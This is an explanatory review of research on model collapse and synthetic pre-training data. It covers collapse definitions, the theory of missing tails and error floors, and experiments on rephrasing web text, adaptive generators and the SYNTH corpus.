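Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same graph if they define collapse differently. Alemohammad and colleagues trained image models on a fixed set of real faces plus accumulating synthetic ones. The error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They counted any increase in error as a failure, so they concluded that keeping real data only delays the decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues defined collapse as error that grows without limit, and concluded from the same curve that accumulation avoids it. Both descriptions of the curve are accurate, but a doubled error is a problem for developers under either definition.

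Definitions can also shift within a paper. Shumailov and colleagues define collapse by the loss of rare content and by output that stops resembling the original, but for the normal distribution they prove that the expected distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this distance grows because the mean drifts, not because the tails vanish. The drift is itself partly a result of averaging over many runs. In a single run, the variance shrinks towards zero, so the mean moves less and less and eventually settles. The average distance keeps growing because the variance stays large in a few runs.

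The forecast that total collapse is remote comes from the table of word frequencies, in which the number of rounds before only one word remains grows in proportion to the amount of data. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that with a quadrillion tokens, people could train trillions of models before noticing anything. This estimate is reasonable for the loss of all variety but not for the loss of the rarest words, many of which can disappear in the first round however large the corpus.

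The two sides disagree less than the argument suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues reject the prediction that models will become useless, but they do expect rare content to disappear, which Shumailov and colleagues call early collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues are surely right that replacing all data is unrealistic, but the evidence for accumulation mostly concerns average loss, which rare content barely affects. They say they know of no work connecting the other definitions of collapse to the choice between replacing and accumulating data. The missing glasses in the CelebA experiment suggest that accumulation slows the loss of rare content without stopping it. The three papers that support accumulation share several authors, so they are not independent confirmations of one another.

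### One outside data point per round

In May 2026 the press reported a much stronger claim, that a single data point from the outside world could be enough to prevent collapse "in all cases" (King's College London, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'*, 2026). The underlying study, *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025; published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026), is about exponential families. These are a class of simple statistical models that includes the normal distribution, the Poisson distribution used for counts, and the distribution for a coin toss.

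In each round, the current model generates M data points, an outside source supplies m more, and the researcher fits the next model to all of them. The loop always collapses if m = 0, but a single outside point per round can prevent collapse forever, even when M is very large. Random errors have no preferred direction, so even a very weak pull towards the truth adds up over many rounds, whereas in ordinary statistics one point among a billion makes no difference.

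The outside point has to be added in every round. Readers could easily miss this in Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*, which describes adding "a single human-made data point" to the training data. The set-up is also replacement with a little new data, rather than accumulation, because the researcher discards all the older points.

Avoiding collapse in this sense does not make the model accurate. Jangjoo and colleagues derive a formula for where the parameters end up after many rounds:

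p(θ) ∝ e^(−2m·D(q‖θ))

Here q is the outside source, and D(q‖θ) measures how far a model with parameters θ is from q. The number M does not appear, so generating more synthetic data does not improve the result.

If a model of a fair coin generates a million flips per round and a real coin adds one, the formula implies that the model's estimate of the chance of heads eventually becomes equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The estimate never gets stuck at 0 or 1 permanently, but it is useless. Ignoring the model and averaging one real flip from each of 100 rounds would give a typical error of 0.05. If the real coin instead adds 100 flips per round, the model's estimate typically lies within about 0.035 of one half.

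Rare outcomes fare worse. If one side of a coin comes up once in a thousand flips, adding a single outside flip per round will produce that side only once in a thousand rounds on average. For most of that time, the model would give it a probability of zero. Adding one outside sentence per round would do just as little to preserve the millions of rare facts in a corpus.

Jangjoo and colleagues also show that regularisation can prevent collapse without outside data. Regularisation, such as weight decay, favours some parameter values over others. Without outside data, the final distribution depends only on that preference, not on the original data. This resembles the outcome of the iterated learning experiments with people. In the Poisson example, the regularisation they tried did not prevent collapse, but outside data did.

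The result therefore carries over to language models only as a principle. The paper is more careful than the announcement, noting that the benefit of outside data depends on the model and the source. It also warns that large neural networks have so many parameters that they work in a different regime from the one it analyses. According to King's College London, the researchers have seen similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, and hope to test larger networks. Developers who keep trillions of human tokens have far more human data than the proof requires, but they need to know how much accuracy they lose, and the proof does not address this for models like theirs.

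A model can also avoid collapse without training on human data directly. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks in which many models learn from one another, which resemble the web more closely than a single chain of models does. A model trained only on synthetic data does not collapse if the model that generated the data learns only from stable sources. But a model collapses if it learns, directly or through other models, from one that has no stable source. A developer who buys or collects synthetic text would therefore need to know what the model that generated it was trained on.

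## How does synthetic data change a scaling law in theory?

Even when synthetic data doesn't make a model worse, error may stop falling as more is added. Generating more then doesn't help a developer who is short of human text. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) derives when this should happen, using a model of learning simple enough to calculate by hand.

### Facts, ranks and a missing tail

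In this model, the world consists of separate facts, and the learner picks up a fact only if it appears in the training data. A few facts are common and most are rare. The i-th most common fact has a probability proportional to i^(−β), with β greater than 1. This pattern is called Zipf's law when it describes word frequencies. If β is 3/2, the hundredth most common fact appears a thousand times less often than the most common one.

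The error is the chance that a new question concerns a fact the learner hasn't seen. After T examples, most facts with a probability well above 1/T have occurred and most of those well below it have not. Adding up the probabilities of the missing facts gives, apart from a constant factor, an error of

T^(−c), with c = 1 − 1/β

When β is 3/2, c is 1/3, so halving the error takes eight times as much data. The data term in Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law has the same form, and here that form follows from the frequencies alone.

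Now a model generates the examples. It can't supply facts it never saw, and a generator trained on T₀ examples has missed most facts rarer than about 1/T₀. Developers also trim the tail on purpose when they exclude the least likely tokens during sampling. Dohmatob and colleagues represent both effects by a cut at rank k: the generator produces the k most common facts in the right proportions and none of the others. The error of a learner trained on T of these examples is then about

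T^(−c) + k^(−(β−1))

The second term is the combined probability of all the facts beyond rank k, and adding synthetic data doesn't change it. The terms are equal when T = k^β, and beyond that point more data is nearly useless. If the cut comes only from the generator's limited training data, the floor is T₀^(−c), the generator's own error, so the new model can match the generator but not surpass it.

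The table shows the error for β = 3/2 and a cut at rank 1,000, calculated from the full sum over facts instead of the approximate formula.

| Examples | All real | All synthetic | 1% real, 99% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.37% | 4.41% | 4.41% |
| 100,000 | 2.03% | 2.56% | 2.55% |
| 1 million | 0.94% | 2.42% | 2.35% |
| 10 million | 0.44% | 2.42% | 1.88% |
| 100 million | 0.20% | 2.42% | 0.94% |

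Going from 100,000 to a million examples more than halves the error with real data, but only lowers it from 2.56% to 2.42% with synthetic data. Another tenfold increase in synthetic data has no visible effect. At 10,000 examples the columns are almost identical, so a small experiment would not reveal the floor.

A generator can also thin the tail without cutting it off. Sampling at a temperature τ below 1 raises every probability to the power 1/τ, which turns the exponent β into a larger one, β′ = β/τ. The error then has no floor, but it falls only as T^(−(β−1)/β′). At a temperature of 0.75, β′ is 2 and halving the error takes sixteen times as much data instead of eight. (The paper's text calls β′ the smaller exponent, but its formula gives a slower decline only if β′ is larger.)

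The error floors add up over several generations, as errors do in linear regression when each generation's data replaces the last. If each generator trains on T₀ examples from the one before, the error after n generations is about T^(−c) + n·T₀^(−c).

### The delayed recovery

The last column of the table shows the effect of adding a little real data. If a share r of the examples is real, a learner can see facts beyond rank k only in those examples, so the error starts falling again once T reaches about k^β/r, or 3 million examples here. Dohmatob and colleagues compare this to grokking, in which a network improves suddenly after a long period of apparent stagnation. Beyond that value of T, the error is about (rT)^(−c), the same as from the real examples alone. In the table, 100 million mixed examples give the same error as the 1 million real ones among them.

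The synthetic examples do help earlier. The mixture of 10,000 examples contains only 100 real ones, which would leave an error of about 20% on their own. With the synthetic examples, the error is 4.41%. In this model, synthetic data does harm only when it replaces real data, because adding it to a fixed amount of real data can only increase the number of facts covered.

*Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to learners that sometimes get a familiar fact wrong, and derived the same sequence of rapid learning, a plateau and renewed learning from the tail. The paper also reported this sequence in an image classification task with a known long tail, though that task is quite different from pre-training on text.

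A developer could also buy data from the missing tail. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that this removes the floor if the purchased data starts almost exactly where the generator's knowledge ends. They call data from deeper in the tail "worthless", which is too strong, because it can still lower the floor. If the purchased data in the example starts at rank 2,000 instead of 1,000, the facts in between stay missing, but the floor drops from 2.42% to about 0.7%.

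The full recovery also depends on each question having one right answer. In ordinary prose, many words could come next, and a model learns their probabilities from all its training text. If that text mixes human and synthetic writing, even a model that learns it perfectly will reproduce the probabilities of the mixture instead of those of human text. Dohmatob and colleagues find that in this case the recovery shrinks to an S-shaped bend in the curve.

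### Divisors and Wikipedia passages

In the clearest test of the theory, researchers trained small neural networks to give the greatest common divisor of two integers, written in various number bases. The networks learn divisors in bursts. When a network hasn't learned the right one, it gives the largest divisor it has learned that divides the right answer. The researchers stopped training some networks after about 300 million examples, used them to label new pairs of integers, and trained new networks on those labels.

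In base 1000, the generated labels gave better results at first. After 90 million examples, networks trained on them had learned 22 of the first 100 divisors, compared with 14 for networks trained on correct labels, perhaps because the generator had smoothed away the hard cases. After a billion examples, the count was still 22 with generated labels but had risen to 33 with correct ones.

Mixing in correct labels produced the delayed recovery. In base 2023, models trained only on correct labels needed a median of 530 million examples to learn a divisor that the generator didn't know. With half the labels generated, they needed 1,140 million, roughly double, as the formula k^β/r implies. With 73% generated, the formula implies about 2 billion, but no run succeeded, even though most lasted for about 3 billion. The researchers suspect that the runs were too short. Another possible reason is that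 the theory assumes rare facts are absent from generated data, whereas here they appear with wrong answers. At 73%, most of the labels for pairs with that divisor are wrong, so more data of the same kind might never teach the model the correct answer.

The team also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 2.2 million Wikipedia passages. Each generation's model wrote the last 32 tokens of every passage to train the next. Extra data helped less with each generation, and mixing in 2% of the original passages restored much of the benefit. At each step, the sampling settings excluded the least likely tokens, which together held up to a tenth of the probability, so the experiment itself imposed part of the cut that the theory predicts.

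### A floor from a small share

*Strong Model Collapse*, by Dohmatob and colleagues, deals with a case in which real data never fully repairs the damage. It uses linear regression with d inputs and noise of variance σ², like the proofs that error stays bounded when data accumulates. Synthetic labels follow a slightly different function from real ones, because the generator has learned the real function imperfectly. The researcher fits a single function to n examples, of which a share s is synthetic, and measures its error on real data. In the simplest case the error is about

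σ²d/n + s²Δ

where Δ is the mean squared difference between the two functions. With endless data, the fit settles on a weighted average of the functions, which lies a fraction s of the way from the real one to the synthetic one. Squaring that distance gives s²Δ. More data locates the average more precisely, but the average is in the wrong place.

Any constant share of synthetic data therefore creates a floor, but the floor may be very low. With σ² at 1, d at 100 and Δ at 0.1, a 10% share gives a floor of 0.001, and the first term falls to that level after 100,000 examples. A 0.1% share gives a floor of 0.0000001, which the first term reaches after a billion examples. The theorem is about the limit of infinite data, and a real training run might never come near the floor.

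Under the same formula, synthetic data can also lower the error. If a developer's real data alone gives an error V, adding synthetic data until it makes up a share s of the total changes the error to V(1 − s) + s²Δ. This is lowest at s = V/(2Δ) and exceeds V once s is greater than V/Δ. When Δ equals V, the best share is one half, which lowers the error by 25%. When Δ is ten times V, the best share is 5%, which lowers the error by 2.5%. These gains require a generator that learned from data the developer lacks. A generator trained on the developer's own examples repeats their noise, so the gain disappears.

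To study model size, Dohmatob and colleagues approximate neural networks with random projections, which let them vary the number of parameters and keep the mathematics tractable. Synthetic data can harm larger models more, plausibly because they reproduce its errors more faithfully. The effect may reverse once a model has enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, but even then the error floor remains. Large language models usually have far fewer parameters than training tokens, so the case where size increases the harm looks more relevant to them.

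The test on language used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and a collection of simple children's stories. Models trained on mixtures with synthetic stories did worse. The paper predicts that their loss will level off with more data, but its results do not show this. The stories treated as real were also written by a language model, Mixtral. The experiment is consistent with the theory but does not establish a floor on loss for human text.

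The floor also depends on the order of the training data. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) analyses a learner that updates its parameters one example at a time, as language models do with batches of text. When real and synthetic examples arrive in random order, a floor proportional to s² remains. When all the synthetic examples come first, the floor disappears, because the later real examples gradually correct the errors. Even then, the error reaches zero only if the supply of real data keeps growing, which a data wall would prevent. Some developers use the opposite order, adding synthetic reasoning data in a separate stage after the main pre-training.

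### Which assumptions hold for language models

The regression assumes that the learner cannot identify which source an example came from. A language model can often infer the source from the style of the earlier text in a document and adapt its predictions for the rest. If a share r of the documents is human, a model that has learned the mixture perfectly gives every human document at least r times its true probability. Its extra loss on the whole document is therefore at most ln(1/r), regardless of length.

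With 30% synthetic data, this limit is 0.36, or under 0.0004 per token in a document of 1,000 tokens. A model that cannot tell the sources apart would have a floor of about 0.003 per token if the generator were perfect except for dropping the least likely 5% of continuations. With 90% synthetic data, the two per-token figures are 0.002 and 0.07. A real model will separate the sources imperfectly and may lose more than the lower figure, but the regression floor does not automatically apply to language.

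Both theories also assume that the quality of the synthetic data is fixed. In practice, a better generator lowers the floor. Giving the generator ten times as much training data cuts the floor by about half in the example with facts and by about nine tenths in regression, where Δ is inversely proportional to the size of the generator's sample. Neither theory includes selection among the outputs by the developer, although some of the same researchers later argued in *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2025) that scaling with synthetic data requires such selection.

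Rephrasing undermines the idea of a missing tail, because the rare facts come from the human document and not from the generator's memory. The number of documents therefore determines where the tail is cut off. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop page for a Porsche cooling part. A model rewrote the page as an encyclopedia article and kept the model years, the two finishes and the comparison with the standard part, all of which it could take from the page without already knowing them. Rephrasing can still introduce errors. A question-and-answer version of the same page answers a question about the standard part's cooling area by saying that it has 100% more than the standard part. Rephrasing probably also narrows the range of phrasing.

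Under rephrasing, the synthetic share s can stay fixed if the developer rewrites each document a set number of times. The assumption that the original distribution is the right standard fails most clearly, because developers don't want a model that imitates the spam and boilerplate of the raw web. If web text differs from the text they want by an error vector a, and rephrased text differs from it by b, the floor for a mixture is the squared length of (1 − s)a + sb. When a and b are equally long and perpendicular, an even mixture has half the floor of either source alone.

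This may be why Kang and colleagues estimated a lower irreducible loss for nearly every mixture with synthetic text than for web text alone. They used unfiltered web pages and measured loss on other collections, including Wikipedia and books. Their result contradicts the claim that synthetic data always raises irreducible loss, but it doesn't test the theorem, which is about error on the distribution the real data came from.

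### An experiment that could detect the floor

A direct test would train models on growing amounts of mixed human and synthetic text, with several fixed shares of synthetic text from one generator. It would measure loss on unseen human text from the same source as the human part of the mixture, and track how the loss above its irreducible minimum changes as the data grows. For comparison, other models would train on human text alone, some on as much text as the whole mixture and some on only its human part. All the models would have to be large enough that their size did not limit performance.

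| Loss with mixed data, compared with human text alone | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Levels off, at a height that rises with the square of the synthetic share | The floor in *Strong Model Collapse* |
| Falls at the same rate, but needs 1/r times as much data | Delayed recovery, with synthetic text adding nothing |
| Falls at a slower rate throughout | A thinned tail |
| Is equal or lower at every size tested | No cost at that scale |

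Average loss might be too coarse a measure to detect the floor. Kang and colleagues' fitted curves missed the loss of their largest runs by 0.41% on average. At a loss of 2.5, that error is about 0.01, more than three times the floor of 0.003 calculated above for a 30% synthetic share. A floor would be easier to see with higher synthetic shares or a separate score for rare facts.

In the theory of facts, the curve bends only when the new model's training data approaches the amount the generator learned from. With a generator trained on 15 trillion tokens, a run of a few hundred billion would end long before the bend, unless the sampling settings also cut the tail. A much smaller experiment could reach the bend if the generator had trained on only a few billion tokens.

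## How much further does rewriting make human text go?

The training loops that collapse run for several generations, and many discard the human text. In real pre-training, a developer usually has a model rewrite human documents once, then trains a new model on the rewrites together with human text. Researchers have measured this single round in well over a thousand training runs.

### How rephrasing works

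Suppose a web crawl contains this forum post: "changed the boiler filter in march, pressure went from 2.1 down to 1.4 bar, check yours!!" To rephrase it, a developer prompts a language model to rewrite the post in a given style, such as that of an encyclopedia. The developer repeats this with other instructions, throws out garbled results, and mixes the rest with human text in the training set.

| Instruction | Possible output |
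|---|---|
| Encyclopedia article | Replacing a boiler's filter can lower its pressure. In one case the pressure fell from 2.1 to 1.4 bar. |
| Question and answer | How far did the pressure fall after the filter change? By 0.7 bar, from 2.1 to 1.4. |
| Word problem | A boiler's pressure falls from 2.1 to 1.4 bar. What percentage is that? 0.7 ÷ 2.1 is about 33%. |

The two pressures come from the human author. The drop of 0.7 bar and the percentage are not in the post but follow from it, so the rewriting model has calculated something the new model would otherwise have to infer. The encyclopedia version also includes a general claim about filters, which comes from the rewriting model and may be wrong.

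A model trained on such rewrites can improve for three reasons that are easy to confuse. It may learn more from each human document because it sees the same facts in several wordings. It may pick up knowledge that the rewriting model had and the documents lacked. Or it may get practice in the formats that tests use. Only learning more from each document clearly makes human text go further. Learning from a stronger model's rewrites helps a weaker model catch up, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to use.

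Rewriting also takes computation. A model needs about two operations per parameter to read a token and two more to write one, while training on a token takes six. If the rewriting model is as large as the model in training, each rewritten token therefore takes two thirds more computation than a human one. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) include the computation used for rewriting in their comparisons in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*.

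### From generated textbooks to rewritten web pages

The first well-known results came from free generation. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Microsoft's Phi-1 outperformed models ten times its size after training on synthetic textbooks. Its successor, Phi-1.5, also relied mostly on them. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, then repeated the approach publicly with Cosmopedia, a collection of 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories generated by the open model Mixtral 8x7B.

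Free generation proved hard to scale. The second version of Cosmopedia contains about 27 billion tokens, less than a five-hundredth of what Meta used to train Llama 3. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper led by the company Pleias, reports that the later Phi models went back to including selected web text.

In 2024 Maini and colleagues proposed rewriting existing web pages instead. The facts are already on the page, so a small model can do the rewriting, and the range of topics is as wide as the web's. They reported that this made pre-training about three times faster. A rewriting model with 1.8 billion parameters gave most of the benefit of one with 7 billion.

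### How much of the training text should be synthetic?

Kang and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of these approaches, training more than 1,000 models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model produced three kinds of synthetic text from unfiltered web pages: clean rewrites in the style of Wikipedia, question-and-answer rewrites, and new textbook chapters that took only their topics from the web. In the main runs, synthetic text made up 0, 33, 67 or 100% of the training data. The researchers measured loss on other collections of English text.

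Models trained only on rewrites learned no faster than models trained only on web pages. But when the data budget was large, models trained on one third rewrites and two thirds web pages reached the same loss five to ten times faster. Training on two thirds rewrites worked about as well at a fixed model size, but fell slightly behind as models grew.

A finer search for the best share of rewritten text used about 400 more models. The best share was near 30% at every scale for clean rewrites, but for questions and answers it fell from about 50% in small runs towards 30% in large ones. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because the search tested 20% and 50% but nothing in between.

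Other teams found different best shares of rewritten text. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, got their highest test scores with 60 to 80%. Roberts and colleagues found that the best share for general text rose with computation, from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22. One likely reason is that their rewriting model stayed the same size while the trained models grew, so rewriting took a smaller fraction of the total computation. For mathematics and code, the best share reached 100%. The best share depends on the purpose, but for general text the best runs nearly always kept some human writing.

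A developer who already filters web pages would probably get less than the five- to tenfold speed-up. Kang and colleagues started from unfiltered pages, so part of the benefit of rewriting came from removing menus, spam and broken sentences. Roberts and colleagues used only filtered text, and found that rewriting helped less with one collection than with another.

Synthetic textbooks did much worse than rewrites. Models trained only on textbooks, or on two thirds textbooks, had a notably higher loss than models trained on web pages. Models trained on one third textbooks overtook those trained on web pages alone after about 20 billion tokens. Kang and colleagues think the textbook results show the pattern that theories of model collapse predict, and they found no such decline with rewrites.

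The textbooks did most harm in the smallest runs, which a mismatch of style would explain better than a missing tail of facts. A model with little training data has less room for a kind of writing that is rare in the test collections. Missing facts could still matter, since a textbook chapter contains only what a 7-billion-parameter model remembers about its topic, but in that theory synthetic text works as well as human text at first and falls behind as the data grows. Kang and colleagues didn't test either explanation directly. They did count words, and found that synthetic text has a slightly narrower vocabulary. That can't fully explain the results, because the mixtures still beat the web pages, which had the widest vocabulary and the closest match to the test collections.

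### When there is no more human text

In these experiments, a developer could always have used more web pages. The data wall is a harder case because the pool of human text is fixed. Larger models and more epochs then both stop helping eventually, as *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) also found, so rewriting has to add something that repetition can't.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, using 200 million tokens from 164,000 web pages, the same amount of text as in their earlier work on repetition. After they tuned the number of epochs and the weight decay, a 300-million-parameter model reached a loss of 3.55 on unseen pages from the same source. They then had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite every page up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. Loss fell as they added rewrites and had almost levelled off at 3.41 with 32 per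 page. Ordinary training would have needed 1.48 times as much human text to improve that much. Because they measured loss on ordinary web pages, practice in a test format can't explain the gain.

The rewrites averaged 708 tokens and the original pages 1,243, so 32 rewrites contain about 18 times as much text as the original page. They were worth about as much as half a page of new human text, so on average a rewritten token was worth less than 3% of a new human one.

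Kim and colleagues got more from the same pages by making longer documents. In one version, they joined all the rewrites of a page and put the original at the end, which raised the multiplier from 1.48 to 1.64. In the other, they cut the page into 33 pieces and had the generator write a passage of reasoning at each cut, leading from the text before it to the text after it. These stretched documents gave a multiplier of 1.80, with less synthetic text than the 32 rewrites.

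Much of the advantage of long documents comes from delaying overfitting. With the best settings for each, training could run for about five times as many steps on long documents as on separate rewrites. When Kim and colleagues trained on long documents with the settings for separate rewrites, the documents still helped, but the advantage no longer grew with the number of rewrites. They suspect that the original works best at the end of the document because a model learns more from reconstructing a detailed page from looser versions than from doing the reverse.

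The generator in these experiments was much stronger than the models it helped, so some of the gain could be copied knowledge. Kim and colleagues checked this by making the trained model five times larger. The gain grew, even though the larger model was closer in ability to the generator and should have had less to copy. This suggests that copying doesn't explain all of the gain, but even the larger model was far weaker than Llama 3.1 8B.

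Roberts and colleagues ran a much cleaner test. They gave every model the same 5 billion tokens of web text, and the rewriting model had the same number of parameters as the model trained on its rewrites. They trained the rewriting model on one pass of that text and taught it to follow rewriting instructions using just 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model. At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, the best mixture with rewrites beat the best run on human text alone.

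For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% with enough computation for three epochs to 71% with enough for 24. By the paper's formula for computation, the model in the longest run trained on each human page about five times and on about twelve rewrites of it. These figures leave out the computation used to train the rewriting model, which is about one epoch's worth. This omission matters much more at three epochs than at 24.

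This is the best evidence that rewriting can get more from the same documents, because the rewriting model knew almost nothing that the documents didn't contain. On general knowledge questions, however, repeating the human text was slightly better until the budget exceeded six epochs.

### Will paraphrasing stop working for large models?

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about large models. They trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters and put repetition and paraphrasing on one scale:

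L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

D is the amount of human text, D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens, and η is the value of one such token compared with a new one. As D′ grows, η falls, so the total contribution ηD′ levels off at a multiple R* of the original text. In their fit, R* also shrinks as the model grows and as it gets more text per parameter:

R* = K·(D/N)^ρ·N^σ

With their constants and 20 human tokens per parameter, the limits are as follows.

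| Parameters | Most that repetition can add | Most that paraphrasing can add |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 11 times the human text | 18 times |
| 600 million | 4.0 times | 0.7 times |
| 7 billion | 1.5 times | 0.03 times |

The last row extrapolates to a model more than ten times larger than any they trained. If it were right, paraphrasing would be useless for every large model, but Roberts and colleagues saw a benefit at 3 billion parameters.

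The two teams probably got different results because they mixed the text differently. The paraphrasing runs behind the table used each human document only once, with up to 16 paraphrases of it, so human text could shrink to a small part of the training set. The other team repeated the human pages as well and searched for the best share of rewrites. Kim and colleagues also say they wouldn't expect loss to keep falling with more rewrites unless they tuned the mixture. The table is therefore a good reason not to replace repetition with paraphrasing, but developers can combine the two.

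### A generator that adapts

In most of these experiments, the generator's output does not depend on what the new model has already learned. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) describes SynPro, a system that changes the generator during pre-training. SynPro trains a model on human text and rewritten text until the model stops improving, retrains the generator by reinforcement learning, has it rewrite the whole corpus again, and continues. The process stopped helping after three rounds.

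Yu and Xiong reward the generator for writing clearly, staying faithful to the source, and producing text that the current model would benefit from training on. To estimate that benefit, they briefly train a copy of the model on a separate reference set and measure how much better it then predicts the new text. An improvement suggests that training on the new text would also help the model predict the reference set.

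They gave each model a fraction of its compute-optimal amount of text, usually a tenth. A 400-million-parameter model trained repeatedly on 0.8 billion human tokens scored as well on nine tests as one trained on 6.6 billion new tokens. With SynPro, the equivalent was 34.1 billion new tokens, or 5.2 times as many. Also at a tenth of the optimal amount, this ratio was 3.7 for 1.1 billion parameters and 3.4 for 2 billion. It reached 8.6 in one run where a small model had somewhat more text.

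Adaptation accounts for much of this gain. The multiplier fell from 5.2 to 2.7 without the reward for useful text, and to 2.1 without any reinforcement learning. Training, which also rewarded faithfulness, raised the share of question-and-answer rewrites that were faithful to the source from 35% to 96%. Discarding the rewrites from earlier rounds also reduced the gain, which matches the finding that accumulating data works better than replacing it.

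### What comes from the generator

Several teams have found that using a larger generator soon stops improving the training text. This suggests that rewriting doesn't work mainly by copying the generator's knowledge, since larger models contain more of it. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper from the data curation company DatologyAI, reports diminishing returns above 3 billion parameters, with only marginal gains from an 8-billion-parameter generator. Kang and colleagues found that a generator with 8 billion parameters beat one with 3 billion, but that one with 70 billion did no better than the 8-billion one, and did worse for clean rewrites.

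Niklaus and colleagues, who generated over a trillion tokens for their comparison, found an even lower threshold for generator size. They rewrote text with five sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on each size's output. The average test score was 13.8 with the 270-million-parameter generator, 15.3 with 1 billion and 14.8 with 27 billion. Using a 4-billion-parameter generator helped with only one prompt, which was especially complicated.

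The instruction and the variety of the output mattered more than the size of the model doing the rewriting. Pages rewritten as mathematics problems, tables, lists of questions or tutorials were better training data than good human web text, while pages rewritten with most of the older prompts, such as imitating Wikipedia, were not. SmolLM2, a small model from Hugging Face, was the best generator even though only 68% of its mathematics problems came with a complete solution. Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, followed the instructions every time, but in a larger sample of 10,000 outputs, 7,619 began with the same label. Niklaus and colleagues conclude that models learn less from uniform text than from varied text with flaws.

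Copying does matter where the generator was trained on a subject that the human text barely covers. Roberts and colleagues trained a model with 22 billion parameters on educational web pages, with 32% of the tokens replaced by rewrites from SmolLM2. Its average loss over 16 collections of text was 0.983 bits per byte (a form of loss that doesn't depend on the tokenizer), compared with 1.061 for the same model trained only on human text. One collection of programming code accounts for a third of this gain, and SmolLM2 had trained on much more code than the educational pages contain. Most of the rest comes from social media and broad web mixtures.

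On eight collections of more careful prose, including Wikipedia and scientific papers, the loss changed by no more than 0.016. For these collections, the rewrites were about as good as the human text they replaced, so they would still be useful if human text were scarce. The generator's performance was also not an upper limit, since the large model beat the generator, SmolLM2, on 10 of the 16 collections with about a tenth of the training computation.

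Copying probably plays a larger part in synthetic mathematics. Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, extracted topics from about 520,000 web documents, recombined them into new questions, and had a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model write the answers. They continued training Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on up to 4.5 billion tokens of this material. The 3-billion model reached 60.0% on a standard mathematics test and the 8-billion model 71.3%, close to what a scaling law fitted to smaller amounts of data had predicted.

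They forecast from the same curves that gains would start to flatten near 300 billion tokens. The 8-billion model would approach its limit at about 1 trillion tokens and the 3-billion model at about 4 trillion. They give no such point for the 1-billion model, which improved more slowly. These forecasts extend the data by a factor of about 70 to 900, and they oddly imply that at 4 trillion tokens the 3-billion model would outscore the 8-billion model, 84.4% to 83.2%. The plateau is best treated as a rough guess about one subject, and it is weak evidence about pre-training on general text.

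In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the researchers generated up to 150 questions from each of 2,000 documents. Rephrasing existing questions soon stopped improving the trained model, but recombining concepts kept improving it up to the largest number of questions they tried.

### Formats that suit the tests

Structured rewrites help most on tests that resemble them. When Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 to turn pages into tables, each followed by a question and answer, the score on a reading comprehension test rose by 18.7 points. That gain alone adds 1.6 points to an average over twelve tests, and the four structured formats raised the average by 2.8 points overall. On HellaSwag, where a model must pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, models trained with tables did worse than models trained on human text. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better data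 with data that matches a benchmark's format.

SynPro's multipliers have the same problem. The reference set that guides its generator is a collection of instructions and answers, so the generator learns to favour that kind of text. At 2 billion parameters, SynPro beat training on new human text by 5.6 points on a set of common-sense questions but lost to it by 2.6 points on HellaSwag, where it trailed at every size. In the run with the multiplier of 8.6, the model trained on 61.2 billion tokens and scored as if it had trained on 67.6 billion new human tokens. A rewritten token can hardly contain more information about language in general than a new human token, so part of the multiplier must come from a better fit to the tests.

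The most extreme case is SYNTH, the corpus behind *It's All Training*. It contains almost 80 billion tokens in several languages, generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and some smaller sources. The selected passages total only about 80 million tokens, so the generators wrote about a thousand tokens for each human one. Most of the corpus is questions with answers and reasoning based on a passage. A fifth of the main questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, so that the model learns not to answer everything confidently.

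The researchers trained three 600-million-parameter models with the same amount of computation, one on SYNTH, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational PDF documents from the web. The last two could not answer multiple-choice questions in a valid form, so the researchers trained them further on about 100 million tokens of conversations and questions. Even then, the SYNTH model led by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 points on open questions. But it had been trained on such questions from the start, and the other two scored no better than chance on a standard test of general knowledge. The comparison shows that SYNTH is an efficient way to train a small assistant, but it is less clear how much more the model learned about the world.

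Niklaus and colleagues got the opposite ranking. They trained a larger model on 21 billion tokens from an earlier release of SYNTH, and it scored 10.0 on their set of tests, compared with 13.8 for a model trained on good web text. The models, releases and tests all differ, so both results can be right, but a large lead on one set of tests doesn't always carry over to another.

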